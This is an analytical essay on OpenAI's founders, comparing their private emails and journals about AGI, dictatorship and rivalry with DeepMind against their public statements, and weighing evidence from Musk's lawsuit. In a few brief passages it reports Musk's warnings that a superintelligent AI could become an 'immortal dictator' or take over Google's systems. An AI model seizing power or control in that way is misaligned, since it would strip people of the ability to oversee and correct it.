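Brockman shared many of Musk's fears but drew gentler conclusions. In November 2015, while drafting OpenAI's announcement, he told Musk that he wanted people to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He must have thought that a particular group might win. But in March 2016 he expected many AIs of about the same strength to keep one another in check, so that none would have a decisive lead.

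When Musk wrote about China in July 2017, Brockman replied "100% agreed" and listed three steps ending in a "government project". He wrote that "we", presumably he and Sutskever, thought the path "must" follow these steps.

He may have thought that only a state could protect AGI from Chinese spies, since he was answering a message about them. He may also have been thinking of the cost, since Sutskever had compared AI research to particle physics nine days earlier, and governments pay for the largest accelerators. Or he may have believed that something so powerful should not belong to a company. OpenAI blacked out the lines that follow his list, so it is hard to tell which of these reasons he had in mind.

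Whatever his reason, the last step fits badly with the idea that the first company to build AGI could do as it liked. Brockman expected the government to still be able to take charge when the time came. A state that took over AGI might gain a decisive advantage over other states, and then the likely ruler would be a president.

In his reply to Musk on the night of 31 January 2018, he proposed a major expansion of OpenAI, with 300 people by the end of 2019, 900 by the end of 2020, custom hardware and a massive data centre. He said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. OpenAI's mission, he wrote, would "increasingly be a superpower as AGI grows near". He seems to have meant that a good cause would help OpenAI attract people and money, since he then called the moral high ground its "biggest tool".

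Under that heading, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety and take a "better red than dead" outlook, and that it was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". "Better red than dead" was a Cold War slogan for people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. If Brockman meant the comparison exactly, "red" is a world in which somebody else has built AGI first, and he would be accepting a bad ruler, even a dictator, to keep everybody alive.

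Scott Alexander had ranked the dangers in the same order in his essay on openness. The ranking is reasonable because people can sometimes overthrow a dictator but cannot reverse extinction. But it is hard to reconcile with a plan for explosive growth, which might push Google to hurry. Brockman perhaps saw no conflict because he thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If AGI was up to ten years away, OpenAI could finish the safety work first and then try to win. He did not say what OpenAI should do if AGI came sooner.

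Brockman did write that OpenAI needed to "communicate" this outlook, so he was thinking partly about its image. But the outlook is more believable because he was writing to Musk, who wanted to hear how OpenAI would catch Google, and he told Musk there was a kind of race OpenAI would refuse to run. He could still have written that if he thought losing meant certain and permanent tyranny, but it would have been hard.

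Brockman's words suggest he strongly believed that it mattered who built AGI first. He stated his fear of an AGI dictatorship in the September 2017 email he wrote with Sutskever. There is little evidence that he thought rivals could never catch up with the leader, and he was willing to lose the race if winning became too dangerous.

### Altman

Altman wrote less about this than the others, at least in the published correspondence. He is not named as a recipient of Sutskever's July memo or the emails about China, and he does not seem to have joined the argument over Google in January 2018.

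Altman's first email to Musk, in May 2015, suggests that he thought being first mattered. His model for the laboratory was the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany, so the comparison suggests a weapon that could decide a war. But Altman also wrote that the laboratory would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation", so he was picturing a world where governments still made the rules for the people who had AGI.

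His plans for raising money suggest the same thing. In March 2018, according to notes by Zilis in the court exhibits, he was designing an investment that would pay back at most 50 times the original stake if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI". A limit that high matters only if profits might exceed it, so he evidently thought AGI could be worth a fortune. But investors could collect such a return only if contracts still held and money still had value, so he was planning for a very rich company that would still be subject to the courts.

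Altman didn't write as if he expected Google to win everything soon, either. On 17 December 2018, nine days before Musk put OpenAI's chances at zero, Altman sent him a cheerful update about video games and robot hands. He hoped that OpenAI's programs could write short stories the next year. He also mentioned that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft". OpenAI had been renting computers from the company it was founded to counter. It may have had no better supplier, but relying on Google would have been risky if Google was close to an unbeatable lead.

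The best evidence from the time on whether Altman feared an AGI dictatorship comes from his partners Sutskever and Brockman, who wrote in September 2017 that he had stood his ground on the long-term control of AGI while they were ready to ignore the issue. He wanted to be chief executive, so he may have been resisting Musk as a rival as much as a possible dictator. In May 2026 he told the jury that the founders "did not think AGI should be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions, according to KTVU. This is consistent with the distributed future he had proposed in 2015. But he was a defendant accused of taking a charity for himself, which gave him a reason to say so, and in his own emails from those years he never described what one person in control of AGI could do.

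## What did the founders tell the public between 2015 and 2018?

From OpenAI's first day, the founders said publicly that they feared powerful AI could be controlled by too few people. They said less about how hard they meant to compete to build it, and nothing about their fear that one of them might end up controlling it.

In two blog posts in early 2015, before he approached Musk, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked for rules that would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. He wrote that what happened with the first such machine would be "very important". That is clearer about the value of being first than anything in his published emails to Musk, although he did not explain what the machine would let its owner do.

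### How the founders wrote the launch post

On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the post announcing OpenAI. Brockman hoped OpenAI could "enter the field as a neutral group", and thought this was the best way for it to become a leading research institution. He cared most about how the post would read to researchers, or at least to those OpenAI wanted to hire. Musk replied that evening that it should appeal more to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He suggested that recruits could read a longer, more detailed version.

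Calling OpenAI "neutral" was generous, because Altman had proposed the laboratory so that somebody would beat Google. Brockman probably meant that OpenAI would have no shareholders to please and would work with anyone. Altman had not sent him the email about Google, but Brockman and Musk were already choosing words for their effect.

Musk chose the size of the announced commitment the same way. He wrote that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so OpenAI should announce $1 billion, and he would cover whatever others did not. The post gave that figure and added that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported in Fortune that technology giants had banded together "to invest $1 billion". According to OpenAI in 2024, the nonprofit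 eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly a seventh of the announced sum. Musk may well have been sincere in 2015 when he promised to cover the rest.

On 8 December Musk sent Altman a new opening for the post, since most people would read only that part and the press would quote it. He wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent and that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that". This was unfair, because in November Brockman had been the one writing for researchers, while Musk wanted to reach the public. Altman replied with his own version about an hour later.

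| Subject | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published on 11 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | The same | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Whose will AI extends | "all individual human wills" | "individual human wills" | The same as Altman's |
| Spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | Almost the same | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
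| Concentrated power | "not overly concentrated" | "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | Nothing |
| What recruits should expect | Low pay | Low pay | Difficult work |

Musk and Altman had both written a warning about concentrated power into the opening, but somebody removed it within three days. The replacement sentence expresses the same wish as a hope instead of a fear, and "evenly" is a stricter standard than "not overly concentrated". But the word "safely" also gave the founders a reason to hold something back later. Altman evidently liked the deleted phrase, since he promises in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

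The word "safely" has since disappeared from OpenAI's launch post. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reproduced the post for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, includes the words "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day. The copy now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) reads only "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It is unclear who changed the sentence or when. The lawsuit is an unlikely reason, because "safely" would help OpenAI show that it never promised to release everything.

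### The fear of concentrated power

The warning dropped from the post came up in an interview the same day. The journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether OpenAI would help the film villain Dr. Evil by giving him AI. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, so their many AIs would probably stop the occasional villain. Brockman made the same argument to Wired's fact-checker three months later.

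Musk was blunter in April 2016. An assistant to Maureen Dowd of the New York Times had asked him about Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had reportedly called his fears of AI "hysterical". In his reply for the newspaper, Musk called AI arguably the most powerful of all technologies and said people should make sure that its power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He added, "That is why we created OpenAI." In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman raised almost exactly this concern when they objected to Musk's terms for the new company.

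In June 2016, at the Code Conference, a gathering of technology executives, Musk said he worried that a despot might get hold of AI. According to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*, he wanted everyone to have an AI agent, so that people's collective will could overcome a bad actor. He explained his fear most fully that September, in an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. He said he was more afraid that somebody would use AI badly, or that a dictator would send spies to steal it from people who meant well, than that it would develop a will of its own right away. He quoted the historian Lord Acton, who wrote that despotism consists in the concentration of power.

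Musk used the word "dictator" in public in April 2018, in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes him saying that a company or small group with godlike superintelligence "could take over the world". None of his emails from those years describes as clearly what the leader in AI could do.

The immortal dictator in Musk's warning was the AI itself. He said that an evil human ruler at least dies one day, whereas an AI would live forever and nobody could escape it. *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) summarized the warning differently, with whoever built the superintelligence becoming the immortal dictator. Sutskever and Brockman had feared a human dictator, who would gain that power by keeping control of a company.

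Brockman raised the subject more gently when he spoke to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives in June 2018. He expected AGI to give states and small groups more influence on the world. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he asked whether all humans would remain "meaningful actors in society", or only those who lived in countries with powerful AGI or owned a share in the technology. He also mentioned that AGI might help with "running countries", but as an example of its usefulness.

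### Openness

Altman's statements about openness at the launch went further than his private plans. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it to, but that everyone would be able to use it, not just a company such as Google. He also said any of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone. Three weeks earlier, he had proposed bylaws under which nobody could release dangerous technology without the board's consent.

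The launch post was more careful. It said OpenAI would share its patents, "if any", and strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, but it did not say they would have to. Higginbotham nevertheless reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available, which was a fair summary of what Altman was telling interviewers.

The founders quietly corrected this within months. In the answers that Musk approved on 21 March 2016, Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research. This was close to what Sutskever had told the others privately in January, but Brockman left out Sutskever's point about recruitment.

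Wired published Cade Metz's feature on 27 April under the title "Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free", which contradicted Brockman's caution. In the article, Bostrom wondered how OpenAI would differ from Google or Facebook if it kept research from bad actors, though he thought it could make a monopoly on superintelligence less likely.

The most revealing evidence on openness comes from Tad Friend's profile of Altman, published in the New Yorker in October 2016. In a conversation Friend described, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, complained that twenty or thirty people in the field believed OpenAI's goal was to build a friendly AI and then release its source code to the world. "We don't plan to release all of our source code," Altman said. He asked his colleagues not to correct the mistake, because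 that usually only made it worse. When Amodei asked what the goal was, Brockman said it was to do the best thing there was to do, and admitted this was a little vague.

So Altman knew that informed people had misunderstood OpenAI and decided not to correct them. He had helped cause the misunderstanding. But he talked about that decision in front of a reporter for a national magazine, so he probably wasn't trying to keep a secret.

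Even the recruiting motive for publishing was partly public. In November 2016, Brockman told a Senate subcommittee that publishing helped companies' laboratories attract top scientists (*Statement of Greg Brockman*). He was describing industry in general and did not say that OpenAI had the same reason.

By the time OpenAI had about 60 staff, probably in the second half of 2017, it was stating more plainly on its website's "About" page that it expected "to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". It promised never to keep information private for private benefit. It also promised to distribute AGI's benefits widely and evenly, which was how Sutskever privately interpreted "Open". In 2015 the founders had wanted to distribute AI itself, and nobody told readers that the promise had narrowed.

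### The rival they seldom named

The launch post does not mention Google or DeepMind. In Levy's interview, Altman cited Google as the kind of company that had to enrich its shareholders, and questioned how much it would share as it approached superhuman AI. He did not mention Hassabis or a plan to rule the world.

At the Code Conference, someone asked Musk whether any company was at risk of using AI to benefit a handful of people at everyone else's expense. Entrepreneur's *Musk Expects an Apple Car by 2020, Fears One Company's AI Use* reports that he paused and answered, "I won't name names but there's only one." He almost certainly meant Google, since he had written to his partners the February before that Google's DeepMind was causing him extreme stress. He did name Google when discussing cars, and praised its work on self-driving. An attentive listener could have guessed which company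 he feared, but Google could not easily reply to an accusation that didn't name it.

Brockman's evidence to the Senate is harder to reconcile with the emails. He cited DeepMind as an example of good practice. It published the methods it had developed on Atari games but kept private the details of how it used them to save energy in Google's data centres. "Perhaps surprisingly," he said, the industry laboratories were publishing everything they discovered. This might have led a senator to ask why OpenAI was needed if Google's laboratory was already so open. Brockman didn't mention the worry Altman had raised with Levy a year before, that Google might stop sharing as it got close to AGI.

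In the 2018 documentary, by contrast, Musk described DeepMind as a laboratory wholly focused on building superintelligence. He suggested that its energy-saving software for the data centres might be a Trojan horse that could take over Google's systems. The suspicion that Hassabis himself might become a dictator does not appear in any of these statements.

Brockman's politeness toward DeepMind may have been sincere, since scientists often cooperate with people whose employers they distrust. He told the House in 2018 that OpenAI had worked with DeepMind on AI that learns people's preferences. The two laboratories had published that research in June 2017, while Sutskever was telling Musk how many more chips OpenAI needed.

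### The race, the chips and the Charter

Musk publicly warned about an AI race between countries while he was pressing for companies to race faster. On 4 September 2017, shortly after Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. That same evening, Zilis and Brockman exchanged messages about how much of OpenAI's new company Musk insisted on owning.

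The Charter was OpenAI's most considered public statement about racing. On 2 April 2018, six weeks after Musk left, Altman sent him the draft and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative" work, but OpenAI dropped "creative" before publishing the Charter on 9 April. The change made the definition harder to meet because it now included physical and routine work. The next day, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) led with OpenAI's ambition to make machines smarter than people.

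In the Charter, OpenAI committed to avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty, a legal term for the duty to put someone else's interests before one's own, was to humanity. Brockman had used nearly the same words to Musk on 31 January, in a list of what OpenAI must do to keep the moral high ground. OpenAI also wrote that it would probably publish less in future for safety and security reasons, so by then it had told the public most of what Sutskever had said in private in 2016.

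OpenAI's boldest promise was to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise seems to express the "better red than dead" outlook that Brockman had told Musk OpenAI needed to communicate.

But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and the emails make this a serious gap. Readers in 2018 would have thought of DeepMind, the laboratory most likely to build AGI first. If the founders still believed what Sutskever and Brockman had written about Hassabis in September, DeepMind might have failed the test, and the promise would not have applied in the most likely case. If DeepMind passed, OpenAI had promised to help a man two of its leaders had described as a possible dictator. The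 published promise was also narrower than Brockman's private slogan, which covered even a bad winner.

OpenAI could also have struggled to tell when a secretive rival's chances had passed 50%. Still, the promise was unusual for a laboratory trying to raise a lot of money, and it would have been awkward to abandon. In March 2019 OpenAI repeated it as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors got nothing. In the principles he published in April 2026, which Euronews (2026) compared with the Charter, Altman expects to work with other AGI projects at times to solve safety problems, but does not promise to stop competing with them.

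OpenAI also told the public in its Charter that it wanted to be a leader. Under "Technical leadership", it says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. On its "About" page, OpenAI wrote more specifically that by being at the forefront, "we can influence the conditions under which AGI is created". Sutskever had written almost the same thing in his July 2017 memo.

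In June 2018 Brockman told the House that the computing power behind the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months (a nearly elevenfold increase each year), and that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups that were building new AI computers. He did not mention that the founders had discussed buying one of these start-ups. The public also did not hear that Sutskever hoped to get ahead through exclusive use of the best chips.

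He also told the House that three of the Charter's four sections contained OpenAI's views on responsible development. He left out the fourth, "Technical leadership", perhaps only because it was off the subject. As a result, the lawmakers read about the need to avoid an "uncoordinated race" and keep to "friendly competition", but little about why OpenAI wanted to be in front.

Brockman said the competing projects needed to be able to come together "under one roof in some form" before anybody built AGI, with companies and, he hoped, governments taking part. This resembles the "government project" at the end of his private 2017 plan. It is also nearly the opposite of the 2015 idea of having many separate AIs that keep each other in check. He did not explain who would control the resulting AI.

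### Who would control OpenAI

In 2015, Levy asked who would oversee OpenAI, and Altman said it would start with just Musk and himself. He thought they were a long way from real AI, so there would be plenty of time to build something better. A year later, he told the New Yorker that he was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were an outsider, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. The board plans that the founders discussed in September 2017 had seats for investors, shareholders and independent experts, but none for anyone the public had elected.

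Altman also said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to be "making decisions to benefit shareholders". It is unclear whether he said this before July, when that was still the plan, or during the summer or autumn, when he was negotiating over a company with shareholders and wanted to run it. On its "About" page, from about the same period, OpenAI praised staff who would pursue the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to their partners that financial return had driven their decisions.

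On 20 February 2018, OpenAI announced in a post about its donors that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. It said that, as Tesla focused more on AI, his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon". The conflict was real, since Musk told the staff that day that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. But OpenAI did not mention the dispute over control or his attempt to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

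Musk had his own reasons to want a public break. On 31 January he had warned the others that he would "publicly reduce my association" unless things improved, because he would not accept a gap between the influence people thought he had and his actual influence. The announcement came before he had formally resigned. On 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was still technically a director and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation backdated to 20 February.

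The Charter, published seven weeks after the announcement, dealt with power over the world but hardly at all with power inside OpenAI. In it, OpenAI promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, perhaps a lesson from the autumn. But the Charter included nothing to prevent one person from controlling the organisation and did not specify who could overrule its leaders.

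### Private and public statements compared

| Matter | What the founders said privately | What they said publicly | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | AGI could make one person a dictator | A company or small group could take over the world | Yes, except that the public version accused nobody at OpenAI |
| The rival's name | Google, DeepMind and Hassabis | Google in 2015, "only one" company in 2016, DeepMind in 2018 | Partly: the fear of Hassabis as a ruler stayed private |
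| Openness | Publish now, partly to recruit, and less as AGI gets closer | Everything for everyone in 2015, with growing reservations from 2016 | Poorly at first, and well by April 2018 |
| Racing | Musk wanted dramatic action to catch Google, and Brockman rejected a race to the wire | Races are dangerous, and OpenAI would help a safe rival close to AGI | Brockman's view does, and Musk's urgency does not |
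| Hardware advantage | Obtain chips that others could not have | Computing power matters, and OpenAI must be at the cutting edge | Partly: OpenAI disclosed the aim but not the method |
| Control inside OpenAI | Two founders feared Musk's control and doubted Altman's motives | Musk left to avoid a conflict with Tesla | No |

### Discretion or deception?

Most organisations would have kept much of this to themselves. A company negotiating for chips does not announce it, because the price would rise and competitors would make their own offers. Publicly calling Hassabis a potential dictator, with no better evidence than the founders had, would have been unfair to him and would probably have ended the cooperation on safety. Partners also need to be able to disagree in private. Sutskever and Brockman admitted they had been afraid to raise their concerns even with Musk and Altman, and they would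 surely have written less frankly for publication.

But OpenAI was asking for more trust than most organisations do. It was a charity that claimed a duty to all of humanity, and the founders knew this reputation was useful. In his January 2018 email, which OpenAI later published, Brockman wanted the organisation to "be perceived" as providing a public good to researchers. He also wanted it to offer government "trusted, unbiased policy advice", having heard that officials mistrusted what companies told them. Within five months, he was giving the House policy advice. There is nothing wrong with wanting to be trusted, but lawmakers have a stronger claim to know about an adviser's interests than ordinary customers have to know about a company's.

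A useful test is whether the missing facts would have changed what a reasonable outsider did. The name of a chip supplier would not have mattered much to anyone except competitors. A researcher who joined in early 2016 to give AI away might have chosen differently after hearing Sutskever's view on openness, and OpenAI's statements on the subject were misleading for some months. The dispute over control matters most by this test. If donors, recruits and the House subcommittees had known that two founders thought the last plan might have produced a dictator, they would have had reason to ask who could overrule OpenAI's leaders.

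The founders misled people about control, the subject OpenAI said it existed to deal with, by leaving things out, though none of their known public statements about it was plainly false. They could have corrected this without describing the quarrel or embarrassing Musk, by including in the Charter the guarantee Brockman and Sutskever had wanted in August 2017 that nobody would have absolute control of AGI.

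## How far can documents chosen for a lawsuit show what the founders believed?

Lawyers chose most of the founders' published messages because they might help win a case. The messages are probably genuine, but quotations from them can mislead when the surrounding lines are missing, and the public does not know what the unpublished messages contain.

OpenAI presumably had the 20 September 2017 email when it first answered Musk's suit in March 2024, but did not use it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever helped write that answer (Fortune, 2024). The email's line about an AGI dictatorship would have hurt Musk, but in the same email two of the three doubted the third's motives. OpenAI reprinted the email only after Musk's lawyers had made it public.

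Musk's lawyers released an email warning that Musk might become a dictator, and OpenAI reprinted the email's doubts about Altman. Each side published criticism of itself, so the email is better evidence than the many documents that only help the side that released them.

### Blacked-out lines and missing conversations

OpenAI blacked out the names of all six people Brockman suggested for the board in his email to Musk of 31 January 2018. The names might show whether Brockman wanted directors who could stand up to Musk and Altman, or mainly people who could attract money. In 2024 a blacked-out name also hid that the email criticising openness came from Hassabis.

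The founders also kept some subjects out of writing. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that he had an idea for getting exclusive use of the Cerebras chips that was "best to discuss on a call". In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Companies often do this for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a deal secret. Even so, a founder's silence on a subject is weak evidence that he had no views on it, especially for Altman, who wrote less than the others.

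The trial filled some of these gaps, but the judge kept some evidence from the jury. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not that neither official had objected. She also excluded a law firm's findings about Altman's dismissal in 2023 and a newspaper article about it. These rules protect jurors from second-hand claims whose sources nobody can cross-examine, but a historian would want to read all the excluded evidence.

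The judge did allow questions about Musk's relationship with Zilis, because it affected her credibility as a go-between. She also allowed questions about his 2017 trip to the Burning Man festival, because it might show how much attention he was paying to the negotiations.

### One sentence in two versions

The most important email exists in two slightly different versions. In the court exhibit, Sutskever and Brockman write that they were considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement" when they realised they had made a mistake. OpenAI's version has "(even the non-solicit agreement)" instead.

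The agreement is a reason to think hard before signing if the word is "given", but one more thing they were willing to accept if it is "even", which makes them sound closer to giving in. The exhibit's "given" is more likely to be right, because OpenAI converted the emails to text for its website. Somebody may have misread "given" as "(even" and then added a closing bracket.

OpenAI's version also gives the wrong time for Musk's second reply, in which he denied giving an ultimatum. In the exhibit, he sent it 51 minutes after ending the discussions, so he had time to reconsider but did not reopen the talks. In the January 2026 ruling (online at FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), the judge dates Altman's reply to the next day, which matches the exhibit. These differences look like carelessness and don't change the argument about dictatorship, but the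 exhibit is the better source for an email's exact wording or timing.

### What Musk's lawyers cut from the call notes

The dispute over Brockman's private papers in January 2026 shows how quoting only part of a document can change its meaning. Musk's lawyers told the court that in 2017 he had insisted that OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". The quoted phrase comes from notes of a call that September, but "remain" was the lawyers' word. In the longer extract OpenAI published, Musk says they must work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also some kind of corporation, so he was describing what OpenAI should become.

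OpenAI also claimed more than the documents support. It wrote that Sutskever, not Musk, had suggested that the company be connected to the mission, but in the notes Musk asks for something philanthropic before Sutskever mentions structure. OpenAI also wrote that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", but all he said about the nonprofit was that it should survive in some form.

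The notes are also a participant's summary, so they may leave out things people said. Nobody in the published part mentions a dictatorship. Sutskever suggests that the company's mission should be to minimise "ex risk" (existential risk) by building friendly AGI. Musk wants to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

### What the longer journal extracts change

Musk's lawyers used Brockman's journal to argue that Musk's co-founders had a secret plan. They quoted Brockman, who concluded on 6 November 2017 that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. Earlier in the same notes, Sutskever says that his preferences are not set in stone and he could be happy in a nonprofit. Elsewhere in the entry, Brockman writes that they would have preferred the company, but would rather have the nonprofit than join Tesla. So he was recording a preference, and they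 had not yet settled on a plan.

The longer extract is worse for Altman. Less than seven weeks after telling Musk that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, he proposed to Brockman and Sutskever that they "figure out the b-corp" if they would not be happy with the nonprofit. He also wanted to avoid a war with Musk and have him stay.

In the journal's most quoted line, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers left out what came next, where Brockman drafted a different statement for Musk, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. He was trying to avoid lying, but his draft would still have kept something important from Musk. A few lines later, Brockman wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out".

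Brockman also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Musk's lawyers quoted him as saying that they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit company, but left out the last three words of his sentence, "just without him". The full sentence makes Brockman look more disloyal, but it is less useful to Musk's case. Musk already knew that his partners had wanted a company, and had wanted one himself, but they were hiding that they no longer wanted him in it.

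OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever's preference for a company was no secret and that they shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. It published no message to Musk that proves this. It also made its own cut in the journal, right after "just without him", and did not say what it had removed.

After the cut, Brockman describes a meeting with Musk, who doubted they could raise the $10 billion OpenAI needed and said donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure, but encouraged them to try. Brockman then wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. According to a repost of a trial report, *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, he testified that he had meant voting Musk off the board. That fits OpenAI's statement that they considered removing Musk and decided it would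 be wrong. But Brockman's sentence also mentions converting OpenAI into a company, so his explanation covers only part of what he wrote.

### The entries about money

OpenAI's post did not include the entries in which Brockman wrote about becoming rich, which the judge had quoted the day before. In one from September 2017, he called this the only chance "to get out from Elon", asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Days after the November entry, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

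How bad Brockman's September entry looks depends on its date, and the ruling gives only the month. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) puts it a few days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. If so, "Elon's terms" were probably a firm commitment to the nonprofit, which would have left Brockman with no shares, and he was thinking about a billion dollars just after offering to carry on with a charity. If he wrote it before 20 September, he was more likely complaining about his share of the proposed company, which is ordinary in a negotiation.

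*Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman denied ever committing to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The documents partly support him. The judge wrote that Brockman had assured Musk through an email to Zilis, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes it as an email from Zilis, telling Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". That is Zilis's account of what Brockman wanted, not a promise in his own words.

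At the trial, Brockman said his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's charity, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The value of Brockman's stake in 2026 is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2017. His journal question about $1 billion is much better evidence because he wrote it at the time and expected nobody else to read it, although a journal records passing thoughts as well as decisions.

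### What the judge made of it

In October 2025, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling that would have ended the claims without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that it had made no false statement to Musk that could count as fraud, and that he had not reasonably relied on one. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 15 January 2026. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk about keeping the nonprofit.

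The judge's wording is cautious because, at this stage, she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, who was resisting the motion. She decided only that a jury could reasonably read the journal that way. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff went further, telling Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances".

The ruling also summarizes the documents imperfectly. Gonzalez Rogers repeated as undisputed that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", though she added in a footnote that the parties might disagree about how to frame the facts. She attributed to Musk the proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", but the phrase was Karpathy's, from an email that Musk forwarded with approval. She quoted Musk's angry reply of 20 September but not the email he was answering, and she did not mention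 a dictatorship.

She also cited Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who was not part of the founders' quarrel. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that he planned a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no stake in a lawsuit when he wrote this, but he was guessing at what the donors thought.

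The judge considered Brockman's journal as evidence of deceit only for the fraud claims, which Musk dropped before the trial. The jury did not rule on the merits of the remaining claims (Fortune, 2026), so no court has decided whether Brockman meant to deceive Musk.

### Fear, bargaining or ambition?

The founders may have talked about dictatorship because they feared one, because it helped them in a negotiation, or because they wanted power and had persuaded themselves that it was their duty to have it. One way to test these explanations is to look at what the founders risked by speaking, since people seldom risk losing their main donor over something they do not believe.

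| Statement | What the speaker risked | What he might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2015: somebody other than Google should build AI first | Almost nothing | A rich donor |
| Sutskever and Brockman, 20 September 2017: Musk could become a dictator | Musk's money and the partnership | Freedom from Musk's control |
| Altman, 21 September 2017: still enthusiastic about the nonprofit | Almost nothing | Musk's continued support |
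| Brockman's journal, autumn 2017: wants wealth, and wants Musk out | Nothing, as far as he knew | Nothing, since he had no audience |
| Musk, January 2018: everyone except Google will be irrelevant | Some of his partners' goodwill | OpenAI's work moved to Tesla |

**Sincere fear** is OpenAI's explanation. Its counterclaims (OpenAI, 2025) said that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever "refused to bow to Musk's demands for control". That flatters Brockman and Sutskever, who nearly accepted his terms. But their email did risk a lot of money. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and, according to Brockman's notes, said that November that he had supplied 70% of the cash. The quarterly payments stopped, although Musk kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

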